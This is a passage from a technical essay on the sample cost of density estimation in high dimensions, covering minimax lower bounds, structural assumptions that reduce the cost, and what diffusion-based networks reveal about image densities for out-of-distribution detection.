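Below that level the statistician can do little better than guess, and gets a constant share of the signs wrong. Each wrong sign puts the estimate off by about $h^s$ across a cell, so the squared error over the whole cube is of order $h^{2s}$. The opponent chooses the widest cells whose signs the statistician can't reliably detect, which makes $h$ about $n^{-1/(2s+d)}$. The squared error is then of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, which is Stone's rate.

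In this construction, the dimension changes the number of cells but not the number of observations needed in each. Finding the sign in one cell takes about $h^{-2s}$ observations there, which is 16 when $s = 2$ and $h = 1/2$, ignoring constants. Observations in one cell don't help find the sign in another, because smoothness only relates the density's values at nearby points. Sixteen observations in each of the $2^d$ cells add up to 16,384 in ten dimensions and about $2 \times 10^{31}$ in 100.

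### What Le Cam, Fano and Assouad add

This sketch has two gaps. It assumes that no test can do better than comparing the two halves of a cell, and it considers only a statistician who guesses signs, although an estimator can return any function.

The second gap is easy to close. We can turn any estimate into a guess by choosing the density in the family closest to it. If the densities in the family are at least $2r$ apart and the estimate is less than $r$ from the truth, the guess is right. So if every guess is unreliable, every estimator must often be off by at least $r$. Statisticians use three standard methods to close the first gap, and *Introduction to Nonparametric Estimation* (Tsybakov, 2009) describes all three in detail.

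Le Cam's method compares two densities. According to the *Minimax Theory* notes, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is at most $(\log 2)/n$, the minimax risk is at least one-sixteenth of the distance between them. Two densities that differ by one bump have a divergence of order $h^{2s+d}$, so this bound makes the condition in the sketch rigorous. Stone used this kind of proof. He put a bump at the point of interest and a compensating dip elsewhere, and showed that any procedure for deciding whether the bump was there has an error probability that stays above a fixed level as $n$ grows.

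Comparing two densities that differ by a single bump gives a useful lower bound on the error at one point, but the bound it gives on the error over the whole cube is far too weak. The bump contributes only $h^{2s+d}$ to the integrated squared error. When the bump is just small enough that $n$ samples can't reliably reveal it, this contribution is about $1/n$, which doesn't depend on the dimension. Tsybakov shows the same failure in regression and fixes it by using many bumps.

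Fano's method handles many densities together. A combinatorial result, the Varshamov–Gilbert bound, guarantees that among the $2^m$ sign patterns on $m$ cells, at least $2^{m/8}$ differ from one another in at least $m/8$ cells. Mistaking one of these for another is therefore always a large error. Fano's inequality, which engineers first used to work out how much information a noisy channel can carry, then bounds the average chance of a wrong guess among $N$ densities:

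$$P(\text{wrong}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{n\beta + \log 2}{\log N}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest divergence between any two of them. Here $\log N$ is proportional to the number of cells, $h^{-d}$, while $\beta$ is of order $h^{2s}$. We can think of $\log N$ as the information needed to pick out the right pattern and $\beta$ as the most that one observation can supply. If $nh^{2s}$ is well below $h^{-d}$, most guesses are wrong, and this is again the condition that $nh^{2s+d}$ is small.

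Assouad's method is closest to the sketch, because it treats the $m$ cells as $m$ separate tests. Suppose that flipping one sign changes the distribution of the whole sample by a divergence of at most $\alpha$. Then for any procedure there is a pattern on which the expected number of wrong signs is at least

$$\frac{m}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{\alpha/2}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, that is a quarter of all the cells. The method works only for error measures that add up across cells, such as squared error, so it doesn't apply to the largest gap between the estimate and the truth.

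The bumps themselves turn out to be dispensable. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, showed that under mild conditions the size of the class alone determines the rate. Let $M(\varepsilon)$ be the logarithm of the largest number of densities in the class that are all at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The best achievable squared error is of order $\varepsilon_n^2$, where $\varepsilon_n$ solves

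$$\varepsilon_n^2 = \frac{M(\varepsilon_n)}{n}$$

For densities of smoothness $s$, $M(\varepsilon)$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$, which matches the count of bump patterns when $\varepsilon = h^s$. Solving the equation gives Stone's rate again. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with dimension because there are so many different smooth densities, and an assumption reduces the exponent only if it rules out enough of them.

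### How many observations the rate demands

Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error, the square root of the mean squared error. Setting $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \varepsilon^{-(2+d/s)}$$

For an error of 0.1, a tenth of the height of the flat density, this comes to:

| Dimension | $s = 2$ | $s = 10$ | $s = d/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{7}$ | $10^{3}$ | $10^{4}$ |
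| 20 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{4}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| 100 | $10^{52}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| 3,072 | $10^{1538}$ | $10^{309}$ | $10^{4}$ |

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) solves the formula for the largest dimension that a given number of observations allows. With $s = 2$ and an error of 0.1, a billion observations are enough for 14 dimensions and a trillion for 20.

These figures set every constant to 1, which can make them far too low, as Silverman's exact calculation for the normal density showed.

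Stone's theorem can't say how large the constants are in high dimensions, because it holds $d$ fixed while $n$ grows. McDonald let both grow and kept track of $d$ throughout. The best achievable error, before squaring, is then of order

$$\left(\frac{d^{\,d}}{n^{s}}\right)^{1/(2s+d)}$$

and kernel estimators again attain it. Solving for $n$ gives the earlier requirement multiplied by $d^{\,d/s}$. For $s = 2$ the extra factor is $10^5$ in ten dimensions and $10^{100}$ in 100. I would not read these as exact budgets: the lower bound applies only to samples above a threshold that itself grows faster than exponentially with $d$.

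McDonald also showed that the error can still go to zero as the dimension $d$ grows with the sample size $n$, but only if $d$ grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$. Roughly, $n^s$ has to outgrow $d^{\,d}$. For $s = 2$, the two are equal at about 11 dimensions when $n$ is a million, and at about 19 when $n$ is a trillion. His motivating example is brain imaging, where a scan may contain 30,000 small volumes that researchers average into 20 to 200 regions. Even with 20 regions, $n^2$ exceeds $d^{\,d}$ only after about $10^{13}$ scans.

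### The same cost for yes-or-no features

The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of features when every feature is binary, even though smoothness and bandwidths play no part. With $d$ binary features there are $2^d$ possible inputs, and an arbitrary distribution can give each any probability, as long as the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose we want to know the probability of every set of inputs to within $\varepsilon$. The largest such error is called the total variation distance. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) notes that a number of samples of order

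$$\frac{2^d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. The obvious method achieves this: estimate each input's probability by its share of the sample. An input with probability $q$ has a typical error of about $\sqrt{q/n}$, and adding these up over $2^d$ inputs gives at most $\sqrt{2^d/n}$.

No method does substantially better, as a simpler version of the bump argument shows. Start from the uniform distribution over $d$ binary features, group the inputs into pairs, and in each pair make one input more likely than the other by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. Finding out which input is favoured takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations from that pair, and there are $2^{d-1}$ pairs, so an estimator needs about $2^{d-1}/\varepsilon^2$ samples in total. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is of order $10^5$ samples for ten features, $10^{11}$ for 30 and $10^{32}$ for 100. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels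 has 784 binary features and would need about $10^{238}$.

*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) points out that no sample size works for every distribution if the number of possible inputs is infinite. This is the discrete counterpart of the opponent who can always cut finer strips. Testing whether a sample came from one given distribution takes fewer samples than learning an unknown one, but *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) cites versions of the testing problem that also need exponentially many.

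### How far the theorem reaches

The minimax risk describes the worst density in a class, which can differ for each sample size. Proofs by Fano's and Assouad's methods show that the average error over many sign patterns of the bumps is also large, so hard cases are common within that family. But we don't expect photographs to follow a flat density with random ripples, and classes that restrict more than smoothness can have much faster rates.

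The theorem is also about estimating a density, which is harder than flagging improbable inputs. The bumpy densities in the proof stay close to 1 everywhere, so a threshold of 0.1 would correctly leave every point in the cube unflagged, whatever the signs of the bumps. The opponent can make Bishop's rule fail by placing the bumps where the density is near the threshold, but then the rule only makes mistakes on points whose density is close to the threshold. The strips with density 2 and 0 are a much more serious problem, and ruling them out requires an assumption such as smoothness.

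The number of samples needed also depends heavily on how error is measured. For distributions over a finite set, *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough if the error is the square root of the summed squared differences, however many possible inputs there are. This number doesn't grow exponentially with dimension mostly because the measure is lenient. For example, the uniform distribution over all $2^{100}$ settings of 100 binary features is only about $10^{-15}$ away from the uniform distribution over just half of them, even though the second gives zero probability to half of all possible inputs.

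Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, worked out the rates for a broad family of measures, including some used to train image generators. Each measure takes a set of test functions and finds the largest gap between a function's average under the true distribution and its average under the estimate. If the test functions have smoothness $r$ and the density has smoothness $s$, the error is of order

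$$n^{-(r+s)/(2s+d)}$$

until it reaches $n^{-1/2}$, which happens once $r$ exceeds $d/2$. Smoother test functions make the task easier because they hardly change across a narrow cell, so the raised and lowered halves of a bump nearly cancel. For the Wasserstein distance, whose test functions have bounded slope, the rate with no assumption on the distribution is $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is above 2, so halving the error in 100 dimensions still takes $2^{100}$ times as much data. Some measures do reach $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. They are little help to Bishop's rule, however, because it needs the density at a particular point, and these measures forgive exactly the fine-scale errors that make a value at a point wrong.

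More computing power can't lower the minimax risk, because the infimum that defines it already covers every procedure, including neural networks, however long it takes to run. The limit comes from how little information each observation provides. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same point about approximating functions, where the choice of method is irrelevant if we know only that the function belongs to a smoothness class with this exponential dependence on dimension. So if a network learns a good density from a few million images, either the images must have structure beyond smoothness that the network exploits, or the network must have drawn on information from outside the sample.

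Assuming more smoothness reduces the number of samples required, because the exponent depends on $d/s$, but for any fixed $s$ the number still grows exponentially with $d$. With 100 dimensions and an error of 0.1, going from $s = 2$ to $s = 10$ cuts it from $10^{52}$ to $10^{12}$. To stop the exponential growth, $s$ has to rise in proportion to $d$. In the last column of the table, this means assuming 1,536 bounded derivatives for a tiny colour image.

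Even that may not be enough, because the constant in the error bound can still grow exponentially with dimension. An exercise in Tsybakov's book concerns densities on a line that contain no frequencies above $a$. These densities are infinitely smooth, and a kernel estimator's integrated squared error is at most $a/(\pi n)$, which shrinks as fast as a parametric method's error. The same calculation in $d$ dimensions gives a bound of $(a/\pi)^d/n$. This bound still shrinks as $1/n$, but for $a = 2\pi$ the constant is $2^d$.

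A firmer result exists for the related task of approximating a function from its exact values at chosen points. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) cites a theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski that, for a class of infinitely smooth functions, any useful approximation requires at least $2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ values. In 100 dimensions that is about $10^{15}$ values, even without noise. *Approximation of Functions* (2026), a survey of such results, concludes that classical smoothness is usually the wrong assumption for high-dimensional problems and that assumptions about a function's structure often work better.

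## How structure in the data reduces the cost

Stone's rate, $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, is the best possible when all we know about a density is its smoothness. Stronger assumptions rule out most smooth densities. Many of these assumptions keep the form of the rate but replace $d$ with a smaller number. Neural networks that model photographs must depend on some structure of this kind, but none of the assumptions below fully accounts for their success.

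### Independent coordinates

The simplest assumption is that the coordinates are independent, so that the density is a product of $d$ one-dimensional densities:

$$p(x) = p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\cdots p_d(x_d)$$

Every observation then helps to estimate every factor. If each factor has two bounded derivatives, a kernel estimate of it has an absolute error of order $n^{-2/5}$. The absolute error of the product is at most the sum of the errors of its factors, which is of order

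$$d\,n^{-2/5}$$

The dimension now multiplies the error instead of appearing in the exponent. With constants set to 1, reaching an error of 0.1 in 100 dimensions takes about 32 million observations, compared with $10^{52}$ when smoothness is the only assumption.

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so pixels are far from independent. A model that treats them as independent is poor at spotting strange images. It multiplies the densities of the individual pixels, so if every pixel has the same distribution of brightness, a photograph gets exactly the same density as a copy with its pixels shuffled.

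### Products of conditional densities

A different product is valid for every density, with no assumption at all:

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

Language models use the chain rule to compute the probability of a text, multiplying the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The chain rule holds for every density, so it cannot reduce the amount of data needed, since the last factor is still a function of all $d$ coordinates.

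If the features are binary, the first needs one probability, the second needs two (one for each value of the first), and the third needs four. The total for $d$ features is $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{d-1} = 2^d - 1$ parameters, the same number needed to list the probability of every possible input.

Splitting a density into conditional densities reduces the number of parameters only if we assume that the conditional densities are simple. If each of 100 binary features depends on just the three before it, 783 numbers describe the distribution, compared with about $10^{30}$ without that assumption. A language model relies on a less explicit assumption, that one network with fixed weights can compute all the conditional probabilities. In a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the last token has about $10^{4694}$ possible contexts. Almost every long context is therefore new to the model,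 and its predictions depend on how the network generalises from similar contexts in its training data.

### Graphs of dependence

In *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation*, Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024) worked out how much it helps to know which coordinates depend directly on each other. They use a graph with a point for each coordinate and lines joining some of the points. They assume the Markov property, meaning that if removing a set of points cuts the graph into separate pieces, the coordinates in different pieces are independent once we know the values of the removed ones. The only other assumption is that the density has a bounded slope.

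The graph's resilience, $r$, replaces $d$. It is the smallest number of rounds needed to remove every point in the graph, when each round removes one point from every remaining connected piece. For seven points in a row, the first round removes the middle point and leaves two rows of three. The second removes the middle of each, and the third removes the four single points, so $r = 3$. If we write the density as a product of conditionals in this order, each coordinate depends on at most $r - 1$ others, so no factor involves more than $r$ coordinates.

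Vandermeulen and colleagues proved that an estimator can achieve an absolute error of order

$$n^{-1/(r+2)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where the rate without the graph is $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. The same rate holds if nobody knows the graph but its resilience is at most $r$. Independent coordinates have $r = 1$, and if the coordinates form independent groups, $r$ is at most the size of the largest group. A central point joined to all the others has $r = 2$, however many others there are. A row of $d$ points, which might represent a sound recording, has a resilience of at most about $\log_2 d$. Only a graph in which every pair of points is joined has $r = d$, so a single missing line already lowers the exponent.

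The constants still depend on $d$. The full bound on the sample size is of order

$$\frac{r\,d^{\,r/2+1}}{\varepsilon^{\,r+2}}$$

for an error of $\varepsilon$. A row of 1,023 points has a resilience of at most 10, so an error of 0.1 takes $10^{12}$ observations by the exponent alone but about $10^{31}$ with the factor that involves $d$. No estimator can improve on the rate for all graphs of a given resilience, but particular graphs may be easier. For trees, which include rows, Vandermeulen and colleagues cite an earlier estimator whose error falls as $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, although that guarantee holds for each density separately and not uniformly over all of them.

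For images, the natural graph is a grid that joins each pixel to its neighbours. Vandermeulen and colleagues tested this on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They compared a pixel's correlations with all the others before and after conditioning on a set of pixels, and concluded that the grid is a valid model. Their result supports the grid but doesn't prove it, because uncorrelated pixels can still be dependent. Some dependence in photographs also spans long distances. For example, a person's eyes usually match in colour, and the skin between them doesn't indicate which colour they are.

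Even if the grid were exactly right, the guarantee would require far more observations than anyone could collect. The resilience of a square grid grows as $\sqrt{d}$. For 31 by 31 pixels, the bound on resilience is 128, so an error of 0.1 requires about $10^{130}$ observations, ignoring constants. Without the grid, it requires $10^{963}$.

### Mixtures of bell curves

Another way to restrict a density is to assume that it is a blend of bell curves, all of the same known width, with centres spread in any way at all. Kim and Guntuboyina (2020), in *Minimax bounds for estimating multivariate Gaussian location mixtures*, proved that the best achievable integrated squared error for such a density is of order

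$$\frac{(\log n)^{d/2}}{n}$$

A kernel estimator attains this rate because bell curves contain almost no fine detail. Blurring any distribution with a bell curve of width 1 shrinks a ripple of frequency $t$ by a factor of $e^{-t^2/2}$. Kim and Guntuboyina used a kernel with bandwidth $h$ that reproduces all frequencies below $1/h$ and discards the rest, so the squared bias is only of order $e^{-1/h^2}$. A bandwidth of $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ reduces this to $1/n$. The variance, which is of order $1/(nh^d)$, then equals the rate above.

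For fixed $d$, the error falls almost as fast as $1/n$, and they describe the dependence on dimension as relatively mild. But the logarithmic factor is large when $d$ is large. In 100 dimensions it is $(\log n)^{50}$, which exceeds $n$ until $n$ reaches about $10^{122}$.

The choice of error measure matters here too, and in a way that bears directly on Bishop's rule. Squared error gives little weight to regions of low density, because both the density and its estimate are tiny there. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities, gives those regions more weight. Under squared Hellinger distance, the best rate is still close to $1/n$, apart from powers of $\log n$, if very few of the centres lie far out. If we know only that the $p$-th moment of the centres' distances is bounded, no estimator beats

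$$n^{-p/(p+d)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With $p = 2$ and $d = 100$ that is $n^{-1/51}$, so the exponential cost returns. The density is infinitely smooth in both cases. What makes the second one hard is the sparse outer region, which is also where a detector has to decide whether an input is improbable.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Points on a circle have a density per unit of length along the circle, but not per unit of area. The same is true of any smooth curved surface, or manifold, inside a space of many dimensions: points on it have a density measured along the surface. The manifold's intrinsic dimension $m$ is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on it near any point. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data with many coordinates lie on or near such a surface.

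If the data lie exactly on the surface, a neighbourhood of radius $h$ contains about $nh^m$ observations instead of $nh^d$. A kernel estimator that divides by $h^m$ has a variance of order $1/(nh^m)$. For a smooth surface and a density with two bounded derivatives along it, the earlier calculation gives a squared error of order

$$n^{-4/(m+4)}$$

With constants set to 1, data on a five-dimensional surface need about 32,000 observations for an error of 0.1, even if each observation has 3,072 coordinates. The surface's dimension, $m$, also determines how fast the Wasserstein distance between the raw sample and the distribution that produced it shrinks. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives the rate for $n$ observations as $n^{-1/m}$, whatever the number of coordinates, $d$.

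The dimension $m$ is unknown for real data, so it has to be estimated from the sample. One method uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. On a surface that is nearly flat at that scale, the chance that the second distance is more than $\mu$ times the first is $\mu^{-m}$. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points when $m = 2$, but for only about one in 1,000 when $m = 10$.

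For points that lie exactly on a well-behaved surface, the chance of getting $m$ wrong can fall exponentially with the sample size. Noise makes the problem much harder because it pushes points off the surface in all $d$ directions, so at distances shorter than the typical push, the data are $d$-dimensional. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere in ten-dimensional space, and all eight tended to give higher estimates as noise increased. The two-neighbour method, among the best without noise, was one of the two most sensitive to it. On spheres of up to 20 dimensions, five of the eight estimators increasingly underestimated $m$ as it grew. A single reported intrinsic dimension for a set of photographs may therefore be too high or too low.

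### Hidden factors measured many times

A factor model includes the noise explicitly. It assumes that a few hidden quantities determine each observation, apart from random errors:

$$Y = \Lambda\eta + \epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ contains $m$ hidden factors with an unknown smooth density, the matrix $\Lambda$ turns them into $d$ measurements, and $\epsilon$ is independent normal noise in each measurement. For example, a machine with three underlying quantities and 500 noisy sensors would have $m = 3$ and $d = 500$.

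*Factor-Assisted Density Estimation* (Chakraborty and Dunson, 2026) proposed a two-step method for such data. The first step estimates the hidden factors behind each observation using a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The second applies an ordinary $m$-dimensional kernel estimator to the estimated factors. Extra coordinates help this method because each is another measurement of the same hidden factors. The error that measurement noise causes in the estimated factors shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

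If there are at least three factors and enough coordinates, the squared error for the density of the hidden factors is of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+m)}$$

This is the best rate possible even for someone who could observe the factors directly. For three factors and $s = 2$, "enough" means $d$ is at least of order $n^{13/21}\log n$. Chakraborty and Dunson also proved that no method can reach the rate if $d$ is well below $n^{2/7}/\log n$. It is not known whether any method can reach it when $d$ is between these two thresholds.

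Bishop's rule needs the density of the observations themselves, and for that purpose extra coordinates also have a cost. Each one brings its own unknown noise level and its own row of $\Lambda$. When $d$ is above the threshold, the bound on the absolute error is of order

$$n^{-s/(2s+m)} + \sqrt{d/n} + 1/\sqrt{d}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in the first term. No method can avoid the term $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the number of observations has to be much larger than the number of coordinates. That is a mild requirement compared with exponential growth.

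In a simulation with three factors and 5,000 observations, the excess log loss per coordinate, which measures the average error in the log density, fell from 0.042 with ten coordinates to 0.00075 with 500. Chakraborty and Dunson caution that dividing by the number of coordinates hides part of the error. The total excess log loss was 0.42 with ten coordinates and 0.38 with 500, so the estimated log density of a whole observation was hardly more accurate. The model is also linear, whereas moving an object across a photograph changes the pixel values in a highly non-linear way.

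### What a denoising network learns about a density

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, developers add normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$, and adjust a network until its guess at $x$ from the noisy image $y$ has the smallest possible squared error. The best guess is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability. An identity from the 1950s and 1960s connects this average to a density:

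$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{E[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}$$

The density $p_\sigma$ of the noisy images is the true density blurred by a bell curve, which is what a kernel estimate with bandwidth $\sigma$ gives on average. The correction that a perfect denoiser makes to a noisy image, divided by $\sigma^2$, is therefore the slope of $\log p_\sigma$. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network's excess denoising error, summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and the model's. A nearly perfect denoiser thus gives a good density estimate, so learning one must take as much data in the worst case as estimating the density.

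To test whether networks learn a density or just store their training images, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Both networks in a pair then generated images from the same random noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, it produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble images in either training set.

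Two networks that share no training images can agree this closely only if the choice of sample hardly affects what they learn, so the variance must be close to zero. A kernel estimator with a very wide bandwidth could also achieve this, but it would blur the estimated density. The networks generated sharp, realistic faces, which suggests that their bias was small too, although Kadkhodaie and colleagues note that good-looking images do not guarantee small bias.

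### Which images suit the networks

A network can reach low variance with 100,000 images only if its design and training exclude most possible densities. Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined which densities remain. Near any image, their denoisers split the input into wave-like patterns that follow the image's contours and fill its smooth regions. The denoisers keep the patterns that stand out from the noise and shrink the rest.

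Patterns of this kind are close to the best possible for denoising artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. As the noise decreased, the networks' denoising error on these images fell at nearly the fastest rate that theory allows.

The networks did less well on images of a single disc. Five numbers describe each image: the disc's horizontal and vertical position, its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. The images therefore lie on a five-dimensional surface, so at low noise the best denoiser removes all the noise except the part along the surface's five directions, leaving a squared error of $5\sigma^2$. The networks also kept wave-like patterns, and kept more of them as the noise decreased. So the networks did not perform best on the data that satisfied the manifold hypothesis perfectly.

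A third test shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, and performance became substantially worse. This shuffle only relabels the coordinates. It changes neither the smoothness of the density nor the intrinsic dimension of the data, so these two properties alone cannot explain the success on ordinary faces. The networks also depended on the arrangement of the pixels, because their designers used convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels in the same way everywhere in the image.

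Wave-like patterns are unlikely to be the whole explanation either. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of them in convolutional networks but reported that transformers, the other main design for diffusion models, do not appear to form them.

### Log densities from separate halves of ImageNet

A diffusion model gives the slope of a log density, and recovering the density itself takes a long calculation. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to output the value directly. Its inputs are a noisy image $y$ and the variance $t$ of the noise, and its output $U(y,t)$ is an estimate of $-\log p(y \mid t)$. Training matches both of its derivatives to quantities that can be calculated from pairs of clean and noisy images:

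$$\nabla_y U = E\!\left[\frac{y-x}{t}\,\Big|\,y\right], \qquad \partial_t U = E\!\left[\frac{d}{2t} - \frac{\lVert y-x\rVert^2}{2t^2}\,\Big|\,y\right]$$

The first objective is ordinary denoising. The second constrains how the density at a point changes as the noise spreads the probability out.

The second objective is necessary because slopes alone do not determine the relative heights of separate clusters, just as someone who measured only the slopes on two islands, and not the seabed between them, could not work out which island is higher. Guth and colleagues demonstrated this in 1,000 dimensions with a mixture of two normal distributions that share a centre but have standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all the data lie close to two spheres, with radii of about 32 and 126, and almost none between them. Denoising alone produced the wrong relative heights, which depended on the network's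 random starting weights. With both objectives, the network recovered the true log density. The second objective works because it links the heights at different noise levels, and adding enough noise merges the clusters. At the highest noise level the distribution is almost exactly a known normal one, which fixes the remaining constant.

They then repeated the test with ImageNet64, a varied collection of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They split the collection into halves, trained one network on $N$ colour images from each half, and compared the log densities that the two networks gave to all $2N$ images. With small $N$, the networks gave the same image very different values. The values converged as $N$ grew, more slowly for images with high densities, and nearly agreed at $N = 100{,}000$. Each image contains 12,288 numbers. In that many dimensions, reducing the error to 0.1 would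 take about $10^{6146}$ observations if the only restriction on the density were that it had two bounded derivatives.

### How widely the log densities vary

Guth and colleagues used a second network, trained on greyscale versions, to compute the log density of all 50,000 test images. The highest density was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest, or a factor of roughly 2,750 for each of the 4,096 pixels. The images with the highest densities showed small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, while those with the lowest were full of texture. A plain grey image had a higher density than any of the photographs, and an image of pure noise had a lower density than any of them.

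Brightness made little difference, but lowering an image's contrast raised its density. The networks that Guth and colleagues trained on faces and on CIFAR-10 also gave skewed distributions of log density, with a longer tail towards high values. Log density would vary much less in simpler models. If the pixels were independent, for example, it would be a sum of thousands of independent terms, whose variations would largely cancel.

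Textured photographs are nevertheless common in the test set. The probability of drawing an image from a group is the group's density multiplied by its volume. There are vastly more possible textured images than nearly blank ones, and this larger volume must nearly cancel their lower density.

The same network's entropy estimate gives a rough measure of how restricted photographs are. There are about $10^{9{,}860}$ possible greyscale images of this size with 256 brightness levels, and the estimate implies that about $10^{5{,}180}$ of them are plausible ImageNet photographs. A random image therefore has practically no chance of looking like a photograph, but there are still far too many possible photographs for any training set to cover.

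### What agreement between networks leaves open

Agreement between two networks is evidence of low variance, but Guth and colleagues note that both could still share the same bias. Bell curves fitted to separate halves of the Old Faithful data would be nearly identical, yet both would miss the gap between short and long eruptions. Two networks with the same design and training method could likewise agree on a wrong answer.

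Checking for bias requires the true density, which is known only for artificial data such as the mixture of two normal distributions. For photographs, the usual substitute is the average negative log probability of held-out images. The network scored 3.36 bits per dimension, and the other models in the comparison scored between 2.99 and 3.81. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias is small. However, the average is a weak check on individual density values, because differences in how images are prepared and scores are calculated can shift it by 0.5 bits per dimension or more. Over 12,288 dimensions, a shift of 0.5 bits per dimension changes the probability by a factor of about $10^{1850}$.

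Guth and colleagues estimate the remaining error in log density at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, or 0.3 per cent of the range across test images. For a greyscale image with 4,096 pixels, that error still corresponds to a factor of about $10^{41}$ in density. A network this accurate can reliably rank a blank scene above a dense texture, but cannot reliably rank two images whose log densities are close.

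Meeting the two training objectives is not proven to produce a good approximation to the true log density. Nothing controls the network's output away from the training distribution, and Guth and colleagues warn that detecting OOD inputs may be unreliable for this reason. Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, have since extended the method to noise that is correlated between pixels and trained models on faces, cats and handwritten digits as well as ImageNet. They aimed to repair blurred or partly hidden images, and the method matched or beat established methods at this task. However, success at the task depends mainly on how the model behaves near realistic images rather than far from them.

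### Whether low intrinsic dimension is the explanation

The manifold hypothesis is a common explanation for why networks can model images, and theorists have shown that diffusion models could benefit from it. Vandermeulen and colleagues list a series of recent papers on the subject. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki proved in 2023 that diffusion models are minimax optimal for smooth densities, up to logarithmic factors. By itself this explains nothing about images, because the optimal rate for smooth densities is the exponentially slow one. Tang and Yang showed in 2024 that diffusion models also adapt to data on a manifold, with a rate that depends on $m$ and not on $d$. Putting $m$ in place of $d$ in the Wasserstein rate for densities of smoothness $s$ gives an error of order

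$$n^{-(s+1)/(2s+m)}$$

when $m$ is above 2. A small Wasserstein error doesn't guarantee an accurate density at each point, and the rate is useful only if $m$ is small.

Guth and colleagues measured the dimension around individual images with their greyscale network. Suppose the images near $x$ form a flat piece of $m$ dimensions. A perfect denoiser removes all the noise except the part along that piece, which leaves a squared error of $tm$. Dividing the error by the noise variance therefore gives an effective dimension,

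$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,E\!\left[\lVert x - E[x \mid y]\rVert^2 \,\big|\, x\right]$$

which depends on both the image and the noise level. Photographs turned out to have no single intrinsic dimension. Over a wide range of noise levels, the values for different images covered almost everything from 0 to 4,096. Simple images with high densities had low-dimensional surroundings even at fairly small scales, whereas densely textured ones had nearly full-dimensional surroundings even at fairly large scales. The measurements are less certain at the smallest scales, where the rounding of pixel values to 256 levels limits the resolution.

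Even if $m$ were only 100, estimating a density with two bounded derivatives along the surface to an error of 0.1 would require about $10^{52}$ observations. The measured dimensions are in the thousands, and Guth and colleagues conclude that these are too high to explain how the networks succeed with 100,000 images. They suspect that the density of natural images has some further geometric regularity that nobody has yet described.

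## What a density value says about whether a point is unusual

Even if we knew the training distribution's density exactly, Bishop's rule could still classify a point as ordinary in a region where data almost never fall. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have high density but little probability if its volume is small. In many dimensions, regions of similar width can have vastly different volumes, and a region's volume also depends on how we choose to describe the data.

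### The densest point of a bell curve

Take a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a distance $r$ from the origin, the log density is

$$\log p(x) = -50\log(2\pi) - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

which is highest at the origin. The squared distance $r^2$ is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so a typical point has $r$ close to 10. Its log density is 50 nats (units of natural logarithm) below the origin's. The origin is therefore $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times as dense as a typical point.

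To find how often data fall at a given distance, we multiply the density by the volume available there. The volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{99}$, so the density of the distance itself is

$$f(r) \propto r^{99}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

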